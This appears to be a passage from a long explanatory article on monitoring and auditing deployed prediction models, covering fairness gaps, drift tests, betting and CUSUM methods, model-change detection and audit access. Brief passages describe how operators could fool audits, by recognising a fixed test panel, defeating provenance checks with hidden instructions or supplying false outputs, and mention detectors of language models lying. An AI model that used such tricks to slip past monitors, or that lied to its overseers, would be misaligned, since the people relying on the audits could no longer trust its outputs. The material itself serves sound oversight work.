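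Much of the disagreement is about what one imagines changing. Changing the race recorded in an application leaves the address the same, but if the applicant had been of a different race from birth, they might well live somewhere else, earn a different amount and know different people. Raskutti and colleagues treat the effects of these two changes as separate questions, along with whether predictions differ between groups on average and whether they differ among people with the same outcome. A model can pass a test for one of these and fail a test for another. Hansen and Loftus note a further dispute over whether it makes sense to treat a social category like race as a cause that one could change by itself.

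The monitor's purpose determines whether use of a characteristic or influence through a proxy matters more. A hospital worried that its classifier will fail on patients without ink needs to know whether the classifier uses the ink. A rejected borrower has little reason to care whether the model received her race as an input or inferred it from her address.

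## Repeating the audit over time

A single audit goes out of date because operators retrain their models and users change their habits. A monitor can collect a new file every month, recalculate the gap between marked and unmarked lesions, and look for changes. But the gap can change even if the model stays the same.

Suppose the clinic runs Model A, which ignores ink, and its surgeons stop marking half of the benign lesions they used to mark. The next 1,000 lesions then include 80 marked benign lesions instead of 160. Melanomas now make up 60% of the marked lesions, up from 43%, so the average prediction for marked lesions rises from 0.36 to 0.46. The average for unmarked lesions hardly changes, and the gap between the two averages grows from 0.19 to 0.30.

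A monitor could easily mistake this for a new model:

| What changed | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons mark 80 benign lesions instead of 160 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| The operator replaces Model A with Model B | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| The operator replaces Model A with Model B, and surgeons mark 300 benign lesions instead of 160 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In the last row, the change in the surgeons' habits hides the change of model. Any measure that uses only *p* and *s* has this problem, including quantile drift, a measure designed for monitoring.

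### Submitting the same cases again

A monitor with query access can avoid the problem by submitting the same set of photographs each month. The surgeons' habits then can't affect the result, so any change in the predictions comes from a change on the operator's side.

The monitor should compare predictions case by case, because Models A and B have the same average prediction for each diagnosis. If the panel were the original 1,000 lesions and the operator replaced Model A with Model B, predictions would rise by 0.06 for marked melanomas and fall by 0.09 for unmarked ones. For benign lesions, they would rise by 0.08 for marked cases and fall by 0.02 for unmarked ones.

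In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) submitted the same public datasets to commercial prediction services two or three times between 2020 and 2022. The services came from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, and returned about 1.8 million predictions in total. Performance changed for more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset, sometimes for the worse.

Measuring accuracy alone would have missed much of the change. On recordings of spoken digits, IBM's accuracy rose by 4% from 2020 to 2021, but 20.6% of its answers changed. Microsoft's confidence rose by about 32% on the same recordings, while its accuracy fell slightly. A user who sent every answer below 90% confidence to a human would then have sent far fewer. Chen and colleagues also compared speakers with American, French and German accents. Google's service became much more accurate overall, but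 the difference in accuracy between accents grew.

A fixed panel gradually stops resembling the cases the model receives in practice. For example, it can't show how the model handles photographs from a camera the clinic bought last week. An operator could also learn to recognise the panel and keep using the old model to answer it. A monitor can reduce both problems by replacing part of the panel each month and submitting the new photographs alongside the old ones at least once before relying on the new ones.

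### Adjusting logged outputs

A monitor with only logged outputs has to compare different cases each month. If it also has the diagnoses, it can compare marked and unmarked lesions within each diagnosis, as in the earlier section. When the surgeons change their habits, the gaps stay at zero for Model A and at 0.15 and 0.10 for Model B.

The monitor can also reweight each month's file to match a fixed reference population. Each case gets the weight

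$$w = \frac{\text{share of such cases in the reference population}}{\text{share of such cases in this month's file}}.$$

With the original 1,000 lesions as the reference, each marked benign lesion in the new file counts as 160/80 = 2 lesions, and each unmarked one as 640/720 = 0.89. Model A's overall gap then returns to 0.19. The monitor can compare this one number across months, but the method fails if a kind of case disappears. For example, if the surgeons stopped marking benign lesions, the new file would contain no marked benign lesions to reweight.

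Neither adjustment corrects for a change in which benign lesions the surgeons mark. Suppose half of the benign lesions look suspicious and get 0.15 from Model A, while the rest get 0.05. The surgeons used to mark both kinds equally often, but to save time they stop marking the harmless-looking ones. The 80 benign lesions they still mark all get 0.15, and the 720 unmarked ones average 0.09. The gap among benign lesions rises from zero to about 0.06, although Model A is the same, still ignores ink, and would show no change on a fixed panel.

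### How weekly tests add up

Chance also moves the numbers. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If a monitor tests a new, independent batch of lesions every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93.$$

The chance of a false alarm passes 50% after 14 weeks. Testing all the accumulated data again each week has a similar problem, because the monitor stops as soon as a random fluctuation crosses the threshold. False alarms accumulate more slowly, but one will eventually occur if the monitoring has no end date.

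The monitor could divide the 5% among the 52 tests and use a threshold of about 0.1% each week. The total risk would then be at most 5%, but a gap would have to be about 3.3 times its standard error to count, instead of 2.0 times. If the number of tests isn't fixed in advance, the monitor could halve the threshold each week, using 2.5% in the first week and 1.25% in the second. By the tenth week, the threshold would be 0.005%, and the monitor could detect only very large gaps.

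### Betting on each new pair

Betting solves this problem more efficiently. Teneggi and Sulam's tests, described earlier, work by betting against a null hypothesis. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a model in continuous use, with a simpler bet on the difference between two groups' predictions.

The monitor again starts with $1. To test for an effect of ink, it waits until the file contains a new marked melanoma and a new unmarked one, and bets that the marked one has the higher prediction. After pair *t*, its wealth is

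$$K_t = K_{t-1}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(p_t^{\text{marked}} - p_t^{\text{unmarked}})\big).$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ controls the size and direction of the bet, and a negative stake bets on the unmarked lesion. The monitor has to choose the stake before it sees the two predictions, or it could win every time. With a stake of 0.5, the first four pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Marked: *p* | Unmarked: *p* | Wealth |
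|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | $1.00 × 1.10 = $1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.75 | $1.10 × 0.95 = $1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | $1.05 × 1.20 = $1.25 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | $1.25 × 1.05 = $1.32 |

If marked and unmarked melanomas have the same average prediction, each bet is fair. Ville's inequality then implies that a monitor that raises the alarm when its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ has a total false-alarm risk of at most $\alpha$. For a 5% risk, the threshold is $20, as in the earlier tests, and the monitor can check after every pair for any number of years.

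Under Model B, the marked melanoma's prediction is 0.15 higher on average. With a constant stake of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group, the wealth typically reaches $20 after just under 50 pairs. The example has 80 unmarked melanomas per 1,000 lesions, so this would take about 600 lesions. In practice it takes longer, because the right direction to bet is unknown at the start. Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it according to which bets would have paid off so far, up to 0.5 in either direction.

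For a true gap of $\Delta$, they prove that the expected number of pairs before an alarm is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}.$$

If the gap were 0.075 instead of 0.15, this limit would be nearly five times as high. A later section covers how the type of output an operator releases affects the time to an alarm.

Two groups rarely have exactly the same average, so a monitor may ignore differences below some tolerance, such as 0.05, by subtracting 0.05 from the difference in each bet. To cover both directions, it splits its dollar between two games, one for each direction, and raises an alarm if either 50-cent stake grows to $20.

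Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests on data about credit default, income and health insurance. Repeating the ordinary permutation test without correction was occasionally faster than betting, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. Betting kept to the intended rate and was almost always faster than the corrected tests. Chugg and colleagues also switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. The corrected permutation tests then gave too many false alarms, because they assume the data do not change over time, while betting kept to the intended rate.

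The method also works when the records are not a random sample, provided the probability that each kind of case entered the file is known. The monitor multiplies each prediction by a weight like the one for adjusting logged outputs. It also shrinks every bet so that it can't lose more than it has. One group with a weight of 5 is enough to shrink every bet to a tenth of its size, which makes the alarm come much later.

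A bet on marked against unmarked lesions tests whether a gap exists, not whether it has changed, so an alarm adds nothing if the monitor already knows that Model B responds to ink. To test for a change, the monitor can bet on the difference between two models' outputs for the same inputs. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test of this kind, which sends each new prompt to a baseline model and a second model, scores both answers, and bets that the scores differ by more than a set tolerance. The monitor could use its saved panel predictions in place of the baseline model.

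A monitor may also want to watch 20 characteristics, or the same characteristic in 20 hospitals. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends betting to many data streams at once. A simple approach is to run a separate game for each stream and average the wealth. If no stream has a gap, the average also has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

### Cumulative-sum charts

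Factories have long used cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts to catch small, lasting changes in a production process. The chart adds up deviations from the expected value and resets to zero whenever the total would go negative, so a long period without a change doesn't delay detection of a later one.

Suppose the operator retrains Model A and the new version responds slightly to ink, with a true gap of about 0.04 among melanomas. If each month's file has 200 melanomas, the standard error of the monthly gap is about 0.03, and a single month's gap has to reach about 0.06 to be significant. The monitor instead subtracts an allowance of 0.015 from each month's gap $g_t$ and adds the result to its total:

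$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + g_t - 0.015)$$

It raises an alarm when the total passes 0.12. If the retrained model starts work in month 3, the chart might look like this:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.085 | 0.110 | 0.145 |

None of the seven gaps is significant by itself, but their total triggers an alarm in month 7. If the true gap stayed at zero, these settings would produce a false alarm about once every 28 years on average. Unlike the betting test, the chart doesn't limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

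CUSUM charts can also track whether predictions still match outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed one for medical risk scores. For a score that starts out well calibrated, the simplest version is

$$C(t) = \max_{t' \le t} \Big| \sum_{i=t'}^{t} (y_i - p_i) \Big|.$$

The chart sums the differences between patients' outcomes and predictions, beginning at the starting point *t′* that makes the total since then as large as possible. To set the alarm limit, the researchers simulate many sets of outcomes as if every predicted probability were correct, and see how high the chart goes by chance.

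Feng and colleagues tried the chart on past records of 2,434 surgery patients, with a model that predicts nausea after an operation. They trained the model on data up to May 2019 and started the chart in December 2019. The chart began rising in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. The model was the same throughout, so the cause had to be elsewhere. They suggest that the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, that different patients had surgery during the pandemic, or that COVID-19 had affected patients' health. The chart can't distinguish between these explanations.

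In a second run, they retrained the model every ten patients, and the chart raised no alarm. The comparison is not quite fair, because this run started monitoring in October 2020, when the shift had probably already happened. Still, their simulations suggest that retraining can prevent alarms, because after a small shift the model often adapted before the chart had enough data to detect the problem.

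### When predictions change the outcomes

Monitoring outcomes is harder when people act on the predictions. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) uses as its main example TREWS, a system that warns hospitals when a patient is likely to develop septic shock. Doctors give antibiotics to the patients it flags, and some of those patients then avoid shock, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

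Looking only at patients who did not get the extra treatment can also mislead. For example, there might be 100 patients with a *p* of 0.6 and 100 with a *p* of 0.1, all correctly calibrated. If doctors treat nobody and the monitor counts any *p* above 0.5 as a prediction of shock, the model is wrong for 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, or 25% overall. Later, doctors trust the model and treat 90 of the high-risk patients. Among the 110 untreated patients, the model is wrong for about 4 + 10, or 13%. Its error rate appears to have halved, although the model and the patients are the same.

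Feng and colleagues recommend comparing outcomes with predictions among untreated patients who have the same *p*. In this example, 60% of the untreated patients with a *p* of 0.6 still develop shock, and 10% of those with a *p* of 0.1, so the monitor correctly detects no change. The comparison works if doctors choose whom to treat based only on *p* and other factors that the monitor holds fixed. It can also work if doctors use information the monitor lacks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time.

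Too much trust in a model can also delay an alarm. In the simulations, the chart took much longer to detect a change in risk when the change was largest for high-risk patients and doctors treated nearly all of them, because few of the affected patients remained in the untreated group.

The same problem affects the test for whether a model uses a characteristic. In a hypothetical example, a model ignores whether patients arrived by ambulance, and 100 of 200 ambulance patients and 100 of 500 other patients would develop shock without treatment. In both groups, the model gives 0.8 to half of the patients who would develop shock, 0.4 to the other half, and 0.1 to everyone else. If doctors successfully treat everyone with a *p* of 0.8, those patients are recorded as not developing shock. Among patients without shock, the average prediction is then 0.33 for those who came by ambulance and 0.18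 for the others. Comparing patients with the same recorded outcome would wrongly suggest that the model uses ambulance arrival.

### Changes in reliance and losses of accuracy

A model can start relying on a characteristic without becoming less accurate. In the earlier example where every lesion gets the average prediction for its diagnosis and marking, Models A and B make the same referrals at a threshold of 0.50. Monitoring only accuracy would therefore miss a switch from one model to the other.

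Accuracy can also fall while the model's reliance stays the same. Suppose the clinic has used Model B for years, with a threshold of 0.65, and then stops using ink. All the melanomas now get 0.61, so the number referred drops from 120 to zero, even though the model responds to ink exactly as before. If an earlier audit had found this reliance, the clinic could have anticipated the drop.

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, treats the two separately. His measure, *explanation shift*, compares how much each input contributes to the predictions on the training data and on new data. Someone monitoring a model without its training data could use their first file as the baseline and get the contributions from a mimic model. A shift in the contributions doesn't prove that the model has changed. For example, if surgeons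 mark more lesions, ink will contribute to more of Model B's predictions even if the model stays the same.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Outcomes often arrive late or not at all, so many operators estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. One popular method starts with a set of cases with known answers. It finds the confidence level $\tau$ for which the share of cases above $\tau$ equals the share the model gets right. On new cases without answers, the estimated accuracy is the share of cases with a confidence above $\tau$:

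$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{\text{number of new cases with confidence above } \tau}{\text{number of new cases}}$$

Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026), in *The dashboard says “perfect”*, tested this on systems that detect attacks on computer networks. They trained models on network traffic from 2017 and tested them on traffic from 2018, then did the reverse. They also tried various ways of adapting the models to the new year without labels. One model classed all the traffic as harmless, so it missed every attack in all six categories. The method estimated this model's accuracy at 100% in all six trials. The model's true accuracy was 28.5% on the 2018 traffic and 44.9% on the 2017 traffic. These figures equal the share of harmless traffic in each year's data.

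This follows from the formula, because a model that is very confident about everything has all its cases above $\tau$, whether or not it is right. A skin classifier that broke and gave every lesion a *p* of 0.01 would be 99% confident that each one was benign. It would miss all 200 melanomas but could still get an estimated accuracy of 100%.

Checking whether two different models agree did little better than using confidence, because both models can fail in the same way. In 12 trials, Ahmed and colleagues used each method to choose the best of the available models. The confidence method never chose the best one, and in six trials it chose a model that missed every attack. The agreement method chose the best model in two trials and one that missed every attack in three.

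One signal that needs no new labels did work in every trial. The researchers used the labelled cases to set a cut-off for each category, then counted how often a new case did not fit exactly one category. This should happen for about 10% of cases, but with the unadapted model it happened for between 42% and 85% of the new year's traffic. A monitor with *p* and a sample of known diagnoses could calculate something similar. However, a model that gave nearly 100% to one category for every case could still pass this check. The study covers only two sets of traffic, both generated in test networks.

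Only some changes in the cases make a model less accurate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect only the harmful ones. Their method generates many variants of a model's last layer that are plausible given the training data, and raises an alarm if the variants disagree with the original unusually often on new cases. An outside monitor can't run this check, because the check requires access to the model's internals and a last layer designed for the purpose.

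### Is it still the same model?

Sometimes the monitor first needs to know whether the operator has changed the model. For an image classifier that always gives the same output for the same image, resubmitting a few photographs and comparing every decimal place of the outputs is a good test. Language models are harder to test because even their probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests.

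Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, get around this by averaging. They send a language model the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. After repeating this in two periods, they calculate

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\big|,$$

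where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in the two periods. A permutation test shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. In experiments on five small models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions.

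The researchers checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the companies they asked confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it doesn't measure ink or any other characteristic. It is most useful as a cheap way to tell when to repeat the full audit. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through a large gateway returned log-probabilities.

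That limitation matters even more for a monitor that can't choose the prompts. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Kim and Lee asked whether such a monitor can tell if a service runs a modified version of a known model. They tested 182 variants from six model families. Using the likelihood of the returned text, which requires only one log-probability per token, they could distinguish descendants of a known model from other members of its family with an AUROC between 0.85 and 1.00.

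Without log-probabilities, the method failed completely, although comparing the texts could still work if the monitor knew the prompts. Even with log-probabilities, it could not identify which descendant was running, and an operator could defeat it with hidden instructions to the model. Kim and Lee therefore recommend using it to decide which services to investigate, not as proof.

Query access gives better evidence. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* reports a test on more than 600 models that found 80–90% of the models derived from another, and 90–95% of those it identified as derived were correct. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the returned text, but the monitor needs its own copy of the model that the operator claims to run. The monitor must also allow for legitimate differences in how operators run the same model, such as a different default instruction or more randomness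 in word choice, because these can look like a substitution.

Whether an audit detects a change can depend more on the choice of queries than on the size of the change. *Trust from afar* tests altered versions of the small language model GPT-2, one of which passed every test made of repeated tokens but failed on the first mixed query. Likewise, a panel meant to detect when a skin classifier starts responding to ink should include plenty of ink-marked lesions, both melanomas and benign ones.

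## What access the audit needs and how outputs can be checked

How much a monitor can learn depends partly on what the operator releases, which could be yes-or-no decisions, probabilities, log-odds or the model's internals. Decisions carry the least information. Suppose Model B's predictions for marked and unmarked melanomas follow bell curves around 0.76 and 0.61, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A monitor that sees only which lesions the clinic referred can still detect the effect of ink, but it needs more melanomas than a monitor that sees *p*:

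| Referral threshold | Marked melanomas referred | Unmarked melanomas referred | Melanomas needed, compared with using *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 71% | 42% | 1.5 times as many |
| 0.50 | 90% | 71% | 2.2 times as many |
| 0.30 | 99% | 94% | 7.6 times as many |

Decisions are most informative when the threshold lies between the two groups' averages. At a threshold of 0.30, the clinic refers nearly all melanomas, so few decisions depend on the ink.

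Log-odds add information only if the operator rounds the probabilities, because anyone can calculate log-odds from exact probabilities. For example, 0.999 and 0.9999 both round to 1.00, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 9.2.

### How many cases each output saves

In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) measured how the type of output affects the length of an audit. They audited small neural networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. One set of networks used a 2018 survey of Californians, and the other used Adult, a standard research dataset. Each audit tested whether the gap between men and women was larger than 0.05. It examined one case at a time and stopped when the evidence was strong enough either way, or after 4,000 cases.

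They tested two kinds of gap. *Statistical parity* compares the shares of all men and all women whom the model predicts to be high earners. *Equal opportunity* compares the same shares among people who really are high earners, so the auditor has to know the outcomes. For the better-trained network on each dataset, the audits used this many cases on average over 20 runs:

| Gap tested | Data | True gap | Decisions | Probabilities | Log-odds |
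|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | California | 0.092 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Statistical parity | Adult | 0.172 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Equal opportunity | California | 0.020 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329* |
| Equal opportunity | Adult | 0.075 | 2,751* | 2,757* | 2,512* |

(* These audits often ended without a verdict.)

Log-odds cut the number of cases by more than half on both datasets for statistical parity. They didn't help for equal opportunity, and on the Californian data the log-odds audit often failed to clear a model that the other two audits cleared.

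The last two columns differ because the audits test different quantities. The log-odds add no information, since an auditor with the probabilities could have calculated them. With decisions, the audit tests the gap that the 0.05 limit refers to. With the other outputs, it tests the difference in average probability or average log-odds, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues had to set a separate limit for each. Different limits would have changed the number of cases needed. Pitsiorlas and colleagues describe these audits as proxies for the audit of decisions, and a proxy can produce a different result. For instance, Models A and B can make identical referrals even though their gaps in average probability differ.

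Audits that could stop early also reached the right verdict less often. With decisions alone, the statistical parity audit on the Californian data was right in 75% of runs and reached no verdict in the rest, while an audit that always used 4,000 cases was right every time. For equal opportunity on Adult, the early-stopping audit was right in 20% of runs and the fixed audit in 100%. The Adult comparison is unfair because the fixed audit used all 3,362 high earners in the file, and the researchers had calculated the true gap from the same people, so it could not have been wrong.

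### More access or more cases?

Goyal and colleagues studied a similar question with a wider range of access. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of which showed which of two groups each example belonged to. They then trained other neural networks as auditors. Each auditor received a batch of queries and the classifier's responses, and estimated the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the classifier's decisions. Higher levels added the classifier's raw score and then its three hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output.

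| What the auditor got more of | Range tested | Reduction in the average error |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Decisions only, up to all hidden layers | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Queries per estimate | 4 to 100 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Size of the auditing network | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 0.02 to 0.10 |

(The figures for queries are for auditing networks with at least 10,000 parameters.)

With 4 or 10 queries, more access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.02. With 100 queries and a large auditing network, decisions alone were enough for an accurate estimate. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two rates of decisions, so it can be calculated from decisions alone. The main problem is having too few of them.

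The benefit of a larger auditing network is harder to interpret. At 50 and 100 queries, the smallest networks had so many inputs that there was room for only one or two neurons per layer, so any larger network would look good by comparison. The auditing networks also learned from 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps were known. Someone monitoring one clinic's model would have no such collection and would instead subtract one group's average from the other's.

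Together, the two studies suggest that a monitor measuring a gap between groups should usually ask for more cases before asking for the model's internals. It should still ask for probabilities, because they make a gap in decisions quicker to detect in some settings and are essential for questions about *p* itself.

### Is query access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need much more than queries. A model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so an auditor with only queries has to guess which ones matter. A skin classifier might fail badly whenever a certain kind of bandage is in view, and an auditor who never thought to test bandages would miss the failure. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how the output responds to small changes in each pixel and use this to search for failures.

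They also object that an auditor with only queries can't tell the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, and that explanations based on outputs alone are often unreliable. They add that a model can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. They want auditors to see the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results as well as the model's internals.

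Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, come closer to defending queries. They call query access the necessary minimum and compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure and the architecture without its weights. A model's outputs are direct evidence about that model. None of the other three determines how the finished model behaves, because the same data and design can produce very different models. Penzel and colleagues, for example, trained two melanoma networks on the same images, and the networks came to depend on different characteristics.

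Cen and Alur don't claim that queries are always enough. An auditor can't tell from outputs what the developers intended or how carefully they worked. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who could read the training objective might have questioned this weighting early on.

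The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because the evidence on each side is mostly about different questions:

| Audit question | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| How large is the gap between two groups? | Decisions or probabilities for enough cases |
| Does adding ink change the prediction? | Queries |
| Is there any input that makes the model fail badly? | Preferably the weights |
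| Why does the model behave this way? | Often the training objective, data and documents |

The experiments with limited outputs cover only the first row. Casper and colleagues' strongest arguments concern the third and fourth rows. Obermeyer and colleagues needed both kinds of evidence to study the health-care score, because they could find the racial gap in the records but could explain it only by knowing what the algorithm predicted.

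Internals also help with some questions about individual answers. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained auditors to detect when a language model was lying. Giving the auditors one hidden layer as well as the text and its log-probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. But the AUROC averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditors had not trained on, even with full access and the most data.

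Operators worry that giving auditors access to a model's weights means giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which auditors can run any analysis on the model, through an interface or in a secure room, but can't copy its weights.

### What happens when the operator limits the data

An operator that agrees to share records may still remove some of them, delete columns or replace the file with something less sensitive. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits to see how much damage this does. One of their models predicted whether people released from prison in Georgia would reoffend within three years. The other predicted whether low-income people in New York State had public health insurance. For each, they measured racial gaps with the complete audit file and calculated a 95% range. They then degraded the file, repeated the audit many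 times and counted how many estimates stayed within the original range:

| What the auditor received | Estimates within the original range |
|---|---|
| Group totals with a little random noise | 100% |
| A random 30% of the records | 68% |
| All the records, but with 1% of the values of five key inputs missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% |
| Artificial records that imitate the real ones | 7% or less |

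An estimate outside the range doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong conclusion. Estimates from the random 30% were scattered around the right answer, so an auditor who reported a proper margin of error would not be misled. The artificial records were much worse because they consistently understated the gaps. One generator, PrivBayes, produced data in which treatment looked equal whether the real gap was small or large. An operator could offer such data in good faith to protect people's privacy, and the auditor would still miss the problem.

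Small samples can even reverse the sign of an estimated gap. In the prison data, where the true gap was 0.07, Zaccour and colleagues report that more than 10% of estimates from 1,000 records, and 25% from 500, had the wrong sign. These shares seem too high, because with groups of those sizes the standard error should be about 0.03 for 1,000 records and 0.04 for 500, which would give the wrong sign about 1% and 5% of the time. The researchers resampled each sample and repeated the experiment on different splits of the data, which probably added to the spread of the estimates.

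Missing columns matter when the auditor has to run the model on the incomplete file. For the insurance model, removing just two or three of the least important inputs made estimates unreliable. For the prison model, it usually took five to seven. When the real gap was large, missing inputs pushed the estimate towards zero. If the file already contains the deployed model's predictions, deleting other columns doesn't change the gap, but the monitor can't adjust for the deleted characteristics, such as rulers.

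The noisy totals use *differential privacy*, which hides whether any one person is in the data. A setting called ε controls the noise, and each count is off by 1/ε on average. In the simulations, ε = 0.5 worked well for the complete files, where an average error of 2 hardly matters among thousands of people. At ε = 0.05, the average error is 20, which would be serious in the worked example because it has only 80 unmarked melanomas.

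Totals can be enough to audit a real system. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only tables of past decisions and outcomes by group to investigate an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But totals can't be broken down by a variable that nobody tabulated. A monitor with only counts by ink and diagnosis, for example, could not check whether lesion size explained the gap.

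Sometimes the auditor gets people's records and outcomes but none of the model's outputs. If it knows the model's type and settings, it can train a copy and audit that, though the results then describe the copy rather than the deployed model. In the prison example, this audit was reliable only with the right settings and about 160% more data.

### Ways to obtain real outputs

The simplest way to get a model's outputs is for the operator to publish them or give them to a monitor voluntarily. Operators seldom do this, and governments have been reluctant too. Zaccour and colleagues report that the Dutch government refused a technical audit of SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud. The UK government stopped using a biased immigration algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge but never released more information about it.

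Public bodies may have to answer records requests, which is how ProPublica got the COMPAS scores. Courts can also order disclosure. Koulish and Evans obtained records this way for a 2021 audit of the risk score that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used. A regulator may be able to demand access that a newspaper can't get. In Europe, data protection authorities may have the legal power to audit algorithms, but they often lack the resources and usually investigate in other ways.

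A customer's own logs are often the best source. A hospital that buys a risk score can store it alongside each patient's later diagnoses and laboratory results, so its files may contain *p*, *y* and much of what a monitor needs for *s*. Obermeyer and colleagues' study relied on records like these from one large hospital. The vendor doesn't have to give access to the model itself, although the vendor's contract may limit what the hospital can share. The results apply only to that hospital's patients and version of the score.

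People who have been scored can donate their own results, but volunteers may differ from everyone else. Suppose Model A gives half of all melanomas 0.80 and half 0.60, regardless of ink. Suppose also that every patient with an ink mark donates, as does every unmarked patient with the higher score, but only half of the unmarked patients with the lower score do. The donated predictions then average 0.70 for marked melanomas and 0.73 for unmarked ones, so ink appears to lower the prediction even though it has no effect.

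### What the law lets outsiders see

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, its 2021 law on automated hiring tools, on 5 July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Under rules issued in 2023, the auditor normally uses *historical data*, meaning records of the tool's actual use, and may use other test data only if there are too few records.

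Outsiders such as journalists get a public summary of the results, but the law does not give them the individual scores. The audit must calculate figures such as selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and *impact ratios*, which divide a group's rate by the highest group's rate. The rules forbid the auditor from inferring missing demographic information, including with methods like BISG, so applicants who didn't state their race are left out of the analysis by race or ethnicity.

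The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 goes further, but it covers online platforms and search engines, so it wouldn't help someone who wants to audit a hospital's skin classifier or a lender's credit model. The very large platforms and search engines have the strongest duties, including independent audits every year. Approved researchers can also request data, and Zaccour and colleagues note that a company can't refuse solely because of its commercial interests.

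The EU's AI Act covers many high-risk systems outside online platforms. As Cen and Alur described the Act in 2024, it requires a *conformity assessment* before such a system goes on the market. Either the provider or an officially designated body carries out the assessment, which doesn't in itself give a newspaper or a university any of the system's outputs.

### Checking that the outputs are real

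An audit describes the deployed model only if the outputs it examines came from that model. An operator might send results from an older version by mistake, or might treat audited cases differently from ordinary ones.

A monitor can't reliably spot false outputs by looking at them. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 1,500 small classifiers, training auditors to tell whether a reported response belonged to the case they had asked about. With decisions alone, the AUROC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. The log-odds added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, so the average stayed below 0.70 even with every layer visible. Access to internals matters more than extra queries for this task, unlike for measuring a gap. The monitor would still do better to find an independent copy of the outputs.

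Patients, applicants and customers often have a record of the result they originally received. The monitor can ask a random sample of them, or their doctors, for that result and compare it with the operator's file. If 5% of the entries in the file are wrong, 59 random comparisons have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, since the operator may have rounded the numbers or rescored old cases with a new model. The monitor should therefore record the date and model version for each result.

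The monitor should also choose the cases. The New York rules allow an audit to leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the public summary discloses the omission. Under a stricter arrangement, the monitor would name random dates or case numbers and the operator would have to supply everything that matches. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) suggests using a public lottery when the test cases are computer-generated. The parties fix the model, the questions and the rule for choosing cases before the lottery is drawn. The next result then determines the cases, so neither side can pick convenient ones and anyone can reconstruct the list.

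### Making the operator do most of the work

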